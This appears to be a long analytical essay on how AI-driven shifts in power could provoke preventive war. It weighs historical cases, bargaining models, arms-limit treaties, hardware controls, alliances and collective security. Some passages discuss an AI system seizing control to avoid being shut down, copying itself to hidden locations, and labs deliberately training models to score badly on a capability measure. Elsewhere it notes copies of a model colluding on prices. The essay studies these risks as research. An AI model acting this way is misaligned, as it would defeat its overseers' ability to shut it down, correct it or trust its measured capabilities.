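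These results assume that B takes all the gains from peace once it is strong. Under Powell's own condition, peace can survive larger shifts in power, because B can promise A everything except what B could later win by fighting. With d at 0.9, A would then accept a one-year fall to about 0.39, compared with about 0.64 if B takes all the gains. An arrangement that held a rising party to generous terms could therefore prevent some wars without slowing anyone's growth.

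### Why AI could shift power quickly

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power fast. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, and companies have good reason to keep buying both. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each improvement can speed up the next. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if together they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

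Fast progress creates this danger only if it is uneven, because A's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to B's. A small lead might help the leader advance faster than others can copy its gains. Even then, nuclear weapons may limit how far a laggard's position can fall. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a leader would have a decisive advantage only if it could keep the harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, and it cites several analysts who doubt that AI could achieve this.

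However, leaders may overreact to the speed of a shift in power. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that declining states treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far it will go. A fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement with the rival. Levy's examples of sudden shifts that made war more likely include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked.

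### Two feared bombs

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to test a nuclear weapon soon, and some wanted to stop it by force. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. Officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by teams from Taiwan.

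A State Department study in April 1964 argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. It concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, since China could not use it without inviting its own destruction. A strike would gain only a few years, and it might miss plants that American intelligence had not found. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

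The decision fits the model, because the United States had around 30,000 nuclear warheads and expected only a small fall in its own chances. It also exposes the model's assumption that the winner of a preventive war never has to worry about its rival again. A strike that only delays the rival is worth much less, unless the attacker can use the delay to secure a lasting lead. In a race to build advanced AI, even a few months' delay might be enough.

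On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Defenders of the raid argue that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been present.

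Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor increased the long-term danger. Before the raid, in her account, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a nuclear bomb but had no determined programme. Afterwards it began a secret one with more money and stronger political support, and a decade later it was close to success. Foreign governments did not learn the programme's full extent until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

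Both sides may be partly right, since the raid closed off one route to a bomb while giving Iraq a stronger reason to pursue another. We can't know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. But the attack led Iraq to replace a visible reactor under inspection with hidden plants, and a strike on a data centre could likewise lead AI developers to work in secret. They would still know how to build their system, and they might already have copied it elsewhere.

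### Fixing the ratio: the Washington Naval Treaty

Rivals can also bargain over power itself. In *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), shifts in power never cause war between fully informed countries that can negotiate over what makes them strong. The rising party can give up some of its future strength, for instance by abandoning an arms programme. In the worked example, B could slow its growth so that A's chance of winning fell by 0.05 a year instead of 0.40 at once. If preventive wars still happen, something must be blocking these deals, such as secret arming or a source of strength that is hard to limit.

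The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a deal of this kind. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun expensive battleship programmes after the First World War, and the United States had the industry to outbuild everyone else. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years, capped any later ones at 35,000 tons each, and also limited aircraft carriers. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters.

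Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' instructions and knew that Tokyo would accept the lower figure if pressed. The codebreaking removed some private information and probably made agreement quicker, but it benefited only the United States. Herbert Yardley, one of the codebreakers, revealed the secret in a 1931 book, when many Japanese officers already resented the ratio.

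The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, and the navies soon competed to build cruisers of that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on further limits, and a second treaty in 1930 limited these ships for the three largest navies only. Japan's navy came to see anything short of equality as an insult and a danger. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the Washington treaty lapsed two years later.

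In 1940 the United States passed a law to expand its navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet, about 70 percent as strong as America's in late 1941, would be only about 30 percent as strong by 1944. Japan attacked in December 1941. It had other reasons too, above all an American oil embargo, but the forecast was a strong argument for attacking early.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) uses Japan and Germany as evidence against the standard models. Those models predict that rising states will keep the peace because they will be stronger later, yet both countries had been rising and went to war. Japan is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because by 1941 its naval planners expected a steep decline. But a model with one rising and one declining party does leave out a country that can be either, depending on which year its leaders have in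 mind.

The treaty limited battleship numbers for 14 years, mainly because battleships were easy to count and, at first, all five governments wanted to save money. It did not limit the industrial capacity that could overturn the ratio, and it could not keep a member from leaving once that member had decided the ratio was unfair.

### Looking for a measure of capability

An agreement to limit AI would need something measurable to restrict, as naval treaties restricted tonnage. Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily useful abilities, limits on how fast AI systems improve, and a ban on systems that improve themselves. His proposals address conflict between AI systems and humanity, but rival states could adopt the same limits. He also argues that there is no neutral compromise, because a deal that allows some self-improvement allows some shift in power. Powell's result makes this less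 worrying, because the weaker side can accept a shift that is slow enough.

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI proposed limits of this kind for the industry. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November he suggested perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on how far systems may exceed human intelligence and to require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

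Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity falls steadily as developers add data and computing power, which would let the parties plan limits in small steps. But the sudden abilities that worry Goldstein can appear without a matching sudden drop in perplexity.

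The measure would also be easy to game. Labs could put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to complete tasks. This can greatly improve a model without making it any better at predicting text. A lab could also deliberately train a model to predict the test passages badly.

Similarly, after the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, the navies began competing in cruisers, and a second treaty in 1930 limited those too. Parties to an AI agreement could also extend its limits to whatever their rivals had turned to. But the second naval treaty came eight years after the first, and AI could change the balance several times in that time.

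Altman and Brockman aim to keep people in control of AI, not to preserve a balance between rivals. A common limit could still help preserve that balance, since laggards could catch up while the leader waited. But it would not make the rivals equal, because a country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of an equally capable model.

### Promising not to use an advantage

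*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States, if it gained a decisive lead anyway, could try to convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would have good reason to doubt a promise made now, because the government making it still has to care what they think and later might not. A penalty for breaking the promise might seem large today but trivial once AI had made the country enormously richer. Governments also get new leaders, and power may change a leader's intentions.

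In the paper's model, the rival cannot tell a restrained government from an aggressive one, so the promise is reliable only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. If such a government would gain 100 from dominance and lose 10 from the damage to its reputation, it will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and break it.

Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would be just as willing to pay. A credible promise needs a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks it. One of the paper's suggestions is to keep many of America's AI chips in a country it doesn't control. Americans could use them remotely in normal times, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

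The chips would have to be worth more than dominance, which is a demanding condition, and an aggressive United States might capture them. The host could reduce that danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike two countries at once. The paper also discusses weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and automatic shutdowns of military data centres after a first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool. The United States could also build new weapons without these restrictions, or use its AI systems to design successors that lacked them. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

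More ordinary measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. These would not stop a determined aggressor, but they might be enough if the rival is unsure how much danger it is in.

Suppose the rival would lose 60 if the United States overpowered it and 10 if it started a preventive war, which would remove that danger. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above one in six. Suppose it also sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one first, and that the United States would use it. If each of these has an even chance, the chance of being overpowered is one in eight, and waiting is better. But the first two could become certain as the American lead grew. The chance of being overpowered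 would then rise to one in two, and the rival would attack unless it had become much more confident that the United States would show restraint. Weak reassurances are therefore most useful early on, when they can provide time to arrange something stronger.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if any state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it is finished rather than rely on reassurance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it is already the default.

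The response could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, then to missile attacks and finally to wider hostilities. The defender would have few good options. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They add that hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it.

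Hendrycks and colleagues intend this standoff to last only until states can agree on a safer way to proceed, and they accept that it would need care. They say governments should make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyberweapons so that they need not use missiles. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service.

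In the model, less destructive attacks make smaller shifts in power worth fighting over, which is a reason for caution about sabotage that does little damage. When war destroyed a fifth of the prize, A tolerated a fall in its chances from 0.70 to 0.65. If an attack destroys only a tenth, the left side of the condition rises from 0.092 to 0.1035, just above the threshold of 0.10, and A attacks. The rising party could foresee this and hold back, as Hendrycks and colleagues might reply, but only if it knows how much progress its rivals will tolerate. AI development has no obvious line comparable to the explosion of a nuclear bomb, so a developer that improves its system a little every week may pass its rivals' limit before either side notices.

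Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a government that doesn't recognize sabotage will try again, and one that wrongly suspects it may retaliate against an innocent rival. An open attack avoids this confusion but risks war between nuclear powers. It could also push the project into hiding, as the raid on Osirak seems to have done. An AI system acting for itself could respond even more simply, by copying itself to places its rivals don't know about.

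### Chips that enforce a balance

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the limits into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could report what the chip was doing and block forbidden uses. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own version of this processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. International staff would oversee production and test random samples. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors testing one in every thousand devices would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one doctored device.

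Such chips could support several kinds of balance, each with its own weakness:

| Rule | What it would leave open |
|---|---|
| Cap the computing power or data used to train a model | Better algorithms would still produce stronger models, and AI could speed up their discovery |
| Cap a model's measured abilities | Developers could cheat on the tests, and a country with more chips could still run more copies |
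| Require the leader to share its best models | Automatic sharing would probably need a trusted third party |
| Let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing | Either bloc could abuse this power |

Aarne and Petrie compare the last option to a gentler version of mutual sabotage. They don't expect blocs to use the switch often, but a lagging bloc could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. In the worked example, the threat would hold B to better terms after it had grown strong, which B could not otherwise promise.

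Leading states would rather offer a narrower guarantee, that they will not use AI to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents or build certain offensive weapons, because they could then keep most of the benefits of their lead. Laggards have reason to refuse. The agreement could ban the threats foreseen now, but when an unexpected one appeared, the laggards might be too weak to demand new terms. They do better to insist on a balance while they are still strong enough to bargain for one.

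Aarne and Petrie also estimate whether states would keep to an agreement. Suppose preserving the balance is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. If breaking the agreement gives the state a 75 percent chance of winning, breaking it is worth 1.125 on average, which is more than keeping it. But a chance of about 11 percent that the renewed race ends in catastrophe for everyone would cancel the gain, which is close to their own figure of 10 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on how much the state wants to win. If victory is worth 3, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 55 percent.

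The chips could either enforce the rules themselves or only report violations. If they enforced the rules, no state could abandon the deal overnight, because changing the rules would require the other parties' digital signatures. But a state that secretly bypassed the controls could break the rules while its rivals were still bound by them, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. If the chips only reported violations, the other states could stop complying as soon as they detected one. Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting would probably be more stable, unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours.

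The technology may also need several more years of development, according to an estimate cited in *Demonstrating Restraint*, and the parties would still have to account for all the powerful chips made before then. If AI shifts power sooner than that, states that fall behind will have to find other protection, most obviously by allying with others that fear the same leading state.

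## Alliances: promises to fight on one another's side

A party that cannot match a rival alone may match it with help. In the simplest case, C promises to fight beside B if A attacks B. If C keeps the promise, A is less likely to win, and if A expects C to keep it, A may not attack. Nearly all the evidence on whether this works comes from alliances between states.

### What A has to believe

Suppose A holds 0.40 of a prize worth 1 and B holds the rest. A would beat B alone with probability 0.6, but would beat B and its ally C together with probability only 0.3. Either war would do A damage worth 0.10. Fighting is worth 0.50 to A if C stays out and 0.20 if C joins in. A gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance that C will help B is below one in three, so the alliance can deter A even if A thinks C will probably stay out.

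C's promise alone would not be credible, so allies also train together and station troops on one another's soil, where an attack on the host would kill them too.

A new alliance also shifts power suddenly, which can provoke a preventive war. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) examine why this rarely happens. They argue that future allies can make concessions to keep their common enemy from attacking, but only if the alliance is weak enough or takes effect slowly enough. Under Powell's condition, with the same values as before (war destroys a fifth of the prize, and next year's prize counts for 0.9 of this year's), A will attack at once if the alliance is about to cut A's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.30. If the alliance will cut it only to 0.55, B can still prevent the attack with concessions. Norway accepted a similar limit when it joined NATO in 1949,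 by assuring the Soviet Union that it would allow no foreign bases in peacetime.

### Dragged in or left alone

Once A is certain that C will help B, A would accept any share above 0.20 rather than fight. B can now demand half of what A holds, and if it demands slightly too much, C has to fight to enlarge B's share. C could discourage such demands by making its promise vaguer, but then B may doubt the promise and make its own deal with A.

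Glenn Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described how both sides of an alliance risk entrapment, where a state is dragged into an ally's war, and abandonment, where its ally fails to come to its aid. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out that reducing one risk raises the other, since supporting an ally can make it more aggressive and restraining it can make it leave. Firm support for an ally may deter an attacker, but it may also convince a nervous rival that the alliance means to attack.

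Careful wording can ease the dilemma. Most American defence treaties since 1945 oblige the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution, without saying how or how soon. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* found that alliances have drawn the United States into far fewer conflicts than many observers assume. But the United States is stronger than any of its allies and can survive losing one, which makes it easier to refuse their requests.

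Allies of roughly equal strength have less freedom. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of several great powers tends towards two opposite mistakes. States may follow a reckless ally into war because they could not survive its defeat, or they may leave a dangerous rival for others to deal with. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to predict which mistake states would make. If leaders believe attackers have the advantage, they fear an ally could fall within weeks and feel they must join the war immediately. If they believe defenders have the advantage, they expect the ally to hold out for a long time and can leave the fighting to it.

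In this account, European leaders before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage and bound themselves tightly to their allies, while leaders in the 1930s believed that defenders had the advantage. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister suggested that Britain take the lead, and some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would exhaust each other. Christensen and Snyder add that both generations were wrong about the military facts. The theory fits both cases well, but it was built to explain them.

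If Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right that AI conflict would favour the attacker, alliances among equally matched AI systems would tend to follow the pattern of 1914. The same would be true if the systems mistakenly believed that the attacker had the advantage.

### July 1914

In 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance, formed in 1882. France and Russia had their own alliance, and Britain had friendly understandings with both but no duty to fight for either. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Serbia accepted most of the terms, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway.

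| Date | Decision | What the treaties required |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even if Russia intervenes | Nothing. Germany had to help only if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary or backed another attacker |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Nothing |
| 30 July | Russia orders its whole army to mobilise | Nothing. Russia had no treaty to defend Serbia |
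| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | Nothing yet. Russia had mobilised but had not attacked |
| 1 August | France mobilises | France had to mobilise with Russia, and to fight if Germany attacked Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | Nothing. Germany's war plan required it |
| 3 August | Italy announces that it will stay neutral | Nothing, as Italy read the treaty, because its allies had started the war |
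| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium and Britain declares war on Germany | An 1839 treaty guaranteed Belgian neutrality, but did not clearly oblige Britain to fight alone for it |

Among the great powers, only France clearly had a treaty obligation to go to war, which it owed to Russia, and Germany attacked France before it had acted on that obligation. The British cabinet had concluded in late July that defending Belgium would be a matter of policy rather than legal obligation. Most of the steps that spread the war were therefore choices that governments could have made differently without breaking a treaty.

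The alliances still influenced those choices. German leaders feared that if they restrained Austria-Hungary, they would lose their only dependable ally among the great powers. Many also thought that if war with Russia had to come, it should come before Russia grew stronger. French leaders similarly feared facing Germany without Russia. Fear of abandonment led leaders in both countries to accept a high risk of entrapment, as Glenn Snyder's dilemma would predict. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, five days before Austria-Hungary did, although Austria-Hungary's quarrel had started the crisis.

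Germany's military plan was the most automatic commitment in the crisis. Germany expected to fight on two fronts and meant to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it had to attack France first even if the war began in the east. On 1 August a misleading message from London suggested that France might stay out. The Kaiser wanted to send the whole army against Russia instead, but his chief of staff told him that they could not improvise the deployment of a million men.

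Italy had time to check whether its treaty obliged it to fight. The Triple Alliance covered members that were attacked without direct provocation, and Italy argued that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor. Italy also had other motives, since its coast was exposed to the British navy and it wanted land that Austria-Hungary held. In May 1915 it joined the war on the other side, after Britain, France and Russia had promised it much of that land. Romania, which had a secret treaty with the same alliance, did much the same in 1916.

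Germany saw this as abandonment, but for anyone trying to keep a war small, it was the one part of the system that worked, because the treaty's condition gave a government both time and an excuse to refuse. Such a condition does not stop a war if only some members use it, however, and the allies that did fight were enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The ally that became a ruler

An alliance can also endanger the members it is supposed to protect. In 478 BC, after a Persian invasion, Athens and many smaller Greek cities formed what historians call the Delian League to continue the war against Persia. Members contributed either ships or money, kept their independence and met in a council on the island of Delos.

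Thucydides describes how this changed. Many cities disliked long campaigns and chose to give Athens money instead of ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, which grew as theirs declined. When Naxos tried to leave the alliance, around 470 BC, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. A few years later Thasos revolted over a mine and some trading posts. It surrendered after more than two years and lost its walls and ships. Sparta had secretly promised to help Thasos by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and an uprising at home kept its army away.

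By 454 BC the treasury was in Athens. When the war with Sparta began in 431, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still supplied their own ships. Pericles told the Athenians that their empire was by then like a tyranny, which may have been wrong to take but was unsafe to give up.

Each payment was cheaper than keeping a fleet, and no single payment put a city in danger. But together the payments slowly shifted power within the alliance to Athens, which could not credibly promise how it would behave once it was the only member with a large navy. The cities might have done better to insist on contributing ships, even if that was less efficient. A group of companies or states that pooled their computing power to run the strongest member's AI system for their common defence would repeat the mistake, unless each could take its share back.

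A dominant member doesn't always turn on the others. France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave the country, and they left. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union invaded within days. The United States and the Soviet Union were each far stronger than the ally that defied them, so the difference was in how much each feared losing an ally and what it was willing to do to prevent it. An alliance of AI systems would also depend on its leading member showing restraint.

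### How often allies keep their word

Research from the 1980s suggested that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure was low because it ignored the treaties' terms. Some treaties required only neutrality or consultation, and others applied only to a particular enemy or region. They counted only the promises that a war had triggered, and found that states kept 74.5 percent of them between 1816 and 1945.

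In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds then studied the broken promises. She argued that governments seldom sign treaties they expect to break, so most violations follow a change after signing, either in a state's power or in the way it makes decisions. This is a bad sign for alliances between AI systems, because within a few months a developer can greatly increase a system's power or retrain it to pursue different goals.

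Later studies found lower rates. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found that states had kept half of all commitments. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, examines their data on defence alliances. Wars tested these alliances 102 times, and members kept their promises 41 percent of the time. After 1945 they did so in 6 of 43 cases, or 14 percent, which implies a rate of about 61 percent before then.

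The cases behind the 14 percent make it less alarming. To count as keeping a promise, an ally had to send at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle. In 1958 China fired hundreds of thousands of shells at islands held by Taiwan. The United States armed Taiwan's aircraft with new missiles, escorted its supply ships and prepared for a possible nuclear strike. China declared a ceasefire after six weeks. The data record this as a broken American promise, because American forces did not join the fighting. They also record two broken American promises in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States was allied with both sides.

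The data count some failures several times. Egypt had four overlapping alliances when Israel, Britain and France attacked it in 1956, and all four count as violated. The Arab League accounts for 7 of the 37 failures after 1945. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, similarly find that a few closely related cases explain the low reliability of large alliances since 1945. With updated data covering two centuries, they estimate that members fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars. That is probably the best single figure, and it is well above the one-in-three chance that A needed to fear in the example.

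Even a perfect count would cover only the alliances that somebody chose to test. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would keep their promises 90 percent of the time, and 20 weak ones, whose members would keep theirs 30 percent of the time. Across all 100, allies would keep 78 percent of their promises. But attackers prefer weak targets. If they attack 4 of the firm alliances and 10 of the weak ones, allies will keep only about 47 percent of the promises that historians can observe. Storm found that only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested by war, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. Despite its importance, NATO never appears in the sample as a tested alliance.

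The bias can also make an alliance look more reliable than it is. Mark Nieman and Doug Gibler argue that democracies seem to be more reliable allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where they seldom have to honor a promise to fight.

### Whether alliances prevent wars

Even a promise that states would keep may fail to prevent a war. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds compared pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 1944. A state was less likely to start a dispute if allies had promised to defend its target, and more likely to start one if an outside state had promised to help it attack or to stay neutral. In August 1939, nine days before Germany invaded Poland, the Soviet Union promised Germany that it would stay neutral. A promise not to interfere can therefore make an attack more likely, even though it sounds like the most peaceful kind.

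Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers (2015) challenged the finding on defence pacts. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, they studied defensive alliances formed between 1816 and 2000. Before 1945, states had more disputes and more wars after forming one. In the nuclear age they had fewer disputes but no fewer wars. This fits the theory that alliances lead towards war because rivals feel threatened and respond in kind.

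Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that the deterrent effect survives many of their critics' changes to the method. One change did matter, but they argued that it suits a test of whether alliances provoke conflict, not whether they deter it. Both groups face another form of the selection problem. States look for allies when they expect trouble, so wars would follow alliances even if alliances did nothing to cause them. Kenwick and his colleagues tried to correct for this but conceded that they had not fully succeeded.

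In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, James Morrow reanalysed both sides' data and found signs that defensive alliances provoke conflict only between parties with no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it otherwise. A possible reason is that old enemies already expect hostility from each other, whereas strangers learn something new when an alliance forms. Powerful AI systems would all begin as strangers, so their first alliances may be the most dangerous. The evidence is only suggestive, but it favours forming alliances early and openly, before any party is strong enough to act if an alliance alarms it.

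### Which side language models choose

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models from 2024 what countries should do about a threatening or rising power. They wrote 100 alliance scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce about 12,000 questions. Each question offered two answers. One was always to balance, by joining others against the threat or building up the country's own strength. The other was to side with the strong power, leave the problem to someone else, or seek dominance.

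All seven models chose balancing most often, with no clear difference between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more likely than the others to leave the problem to someone else. Qwen2 72B relatively often recommended that China, the United States and India seek dominance.

This reveals very little about how AI systems would behave as allies. Balancing was an option in every question and each alternative in only some, so a model that answered at random would have chosen balancing half the time and appeared to favor it. A country could also "balance" by arming itself without any ally. The models, now long obsolete, gave advice in English on one decision at a time, with nothing at stake for themselves. A better test would let a model sign an alliance, then put its partner under attack and see whether the model helped even at a loss to itself. In Payne's war games, models often went further than they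 had announced once a crisis became serious, which suggests that a model's actions in such a test could differ from its advice.

### Promises that carry themselves out

AI systems could make one kind of alliance that states never could. C's system might watch for an attack on B and respond the moment it detects one, without asking its owner. If A can confirm that this program controls C's response, A no longer has to guess whether C will defend B. C can no longer abandon B, and C's owner no longer has time to decide to stay out of the war, as Italy did.

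Suppose ten parties form two blocs of five, and allies always keep their promises to fight for one another. Each party has a 1 percent chance per year of mistaking an accident for an attack by the other bloc. If every mistake automatically brings in all ten, the chance of a general war within a decade is 63 percent. If people review each alarm and catch nine in ten of the false ones, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

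Programs can have conditions, as the Triple Alliance did. C's system could refuse to help if B struck first or had raised its demands since signing, which would address entrapment. But someone has to decide whether B provoked the attack. Governments were still arguing decades later about who provoked the war in 1914, and a cyberattack can be made to look as if it came from someone else. If B controls the sensors that C's program relies on, B can fake an attack.

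A more cautious design would automate only the help that would do little harm if the alarm were false. An ally could immediately receive software fixes, spare computing power and a safe place to store copies of its system, while any counterattack waited for a decision. American help to Taiwan in 1958 was roughly like this. Like any arrangement that delays a counterattack, this design protects only an ally that can survive the first attack. Spare computing power can also be used to attack, so the allies would have to limit what the recipient could run on it.

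### Blocs of similar systems

States usually choose allies because they fear the same enemy. AI systems might choose partners that resemble them, because a system can predict a copy of itself better than it can predict a different system. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model quickly agreed on prices or a truce, but copies also betrayed one another simultaneously. Nobody has shown that similarity would hold an alliance together if its members had to make real sacrifices.

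If it did, parties might form blocs by developer, whatever their governments preferred. These blocs would be hard to rebalance. In the usual account of the balance of power, parties that fear the strongest side join the weaker one, but a system that allies only with its own kind would not switch sides.

Blocs of similar systems would also be weaker than they look. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables a given system. The chance of disabling all five members of an alliance is one in 100,000 if they run unrelated systems, but could be as high as one in ten if they run the same model. An alliance of five copies may therefore have the computing power of five parties but be no more resilient than one, and the enemy may realize this before the allies do.

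Nobody can say how much stronger two AI systems become by working together, or how much one gains from a partner's secret methods, whereas general staffs in 1914 could at least count divisions and railway lines. Allied governments used to need years to build up an army, but one party can send another a copy of its best model in hours. Benson and Smith's allies would have to avoid this kind of sudden shift. They could agree to share models in stages and tell their rival the schedule, but they cannot recall a copy if the alliance breaks up.

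The rival naturally responds by finding allies of its own. Each new member of one alliance then makes the other less secure, as in Europe before 1914, unless both blocs belong to a wider arrangement that promises to protect even the party each of them fears.

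## Collective security: a promise by all to act against any attacker

Collective security is meant to prevent rival blocs from forming by including every party. A member may therefore have to defend a party it fears, or act against a friend. Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, dates the idea to 1914, though nobody used the name until the 1930s.

Collective security needs a rule against attack, a way to determine that a member has broken it, a duty to respond when that happens, and a response strong enough to defeat the attacker. If every would-be attacker expects all of this to work, nobody attacks, and members have to do very little to keep the promise.

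Such a promise could discourage attacks by making them more likely to fail and by making peace safer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that earns the same reward in every period and values each period's reward at 99 percent of the one before. In each period there is a 1 percent chance that people will shut the system down, unless it has already seized control. Staying peaceful is worth about 50 periods of reward to this system, and seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the attempt. The model includes only one AI system, and its attempt always succeeds, but the same arithmetic can be applied to a system that fears being destroyed by rivals. If the other parties would destroy an attacker half the time, an attack is worth at most 49.5, slightly less than peace. If their protection also cuts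 the system's own risk of destruction to 0.1 percent per period, peace is worth 91, and attacking is better only if its chance of success is above 92 percent.

### Three bystanders

The duty to respond is the weakest part of collective security. Suppose five equally strong AI systems have promised to defend one another, and one of them attacks another. The attack fails if at least two of the three bystanders help the victim. Helping lowers a bystander's payoff by 3. If the attack fails, every bystander's payoff rises by 10, including any that didn't help, because a successful attacker might attack them next.

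If all three help, each is better off by 7. But one bystander's help changes the result only if exactly one of the other two joins in. If each of the others joins with probability 0.9, the chance of this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Helping therefore brings an expected gain of 1.8 but a loss of 3, so the bystander does better by staying out.

The other two can work this out too, so they won't keep joining with probability 0.9. The probability settles at about 0.82, where the expected gain from joining equals the cost, and the bystanders still defeat the attacker 91 percent of the time. That would deter many attackers. But a much worse outcome is also possible with the same numbers. If each bystander expects the others to stay out, its own help would be wasted, so nobody helps and the attacker wins. The bystanders could avoid this by naming two helpers in advance, each of whom would know that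 the defence fails without it, but the attacker would then also know which two systems to disable first.

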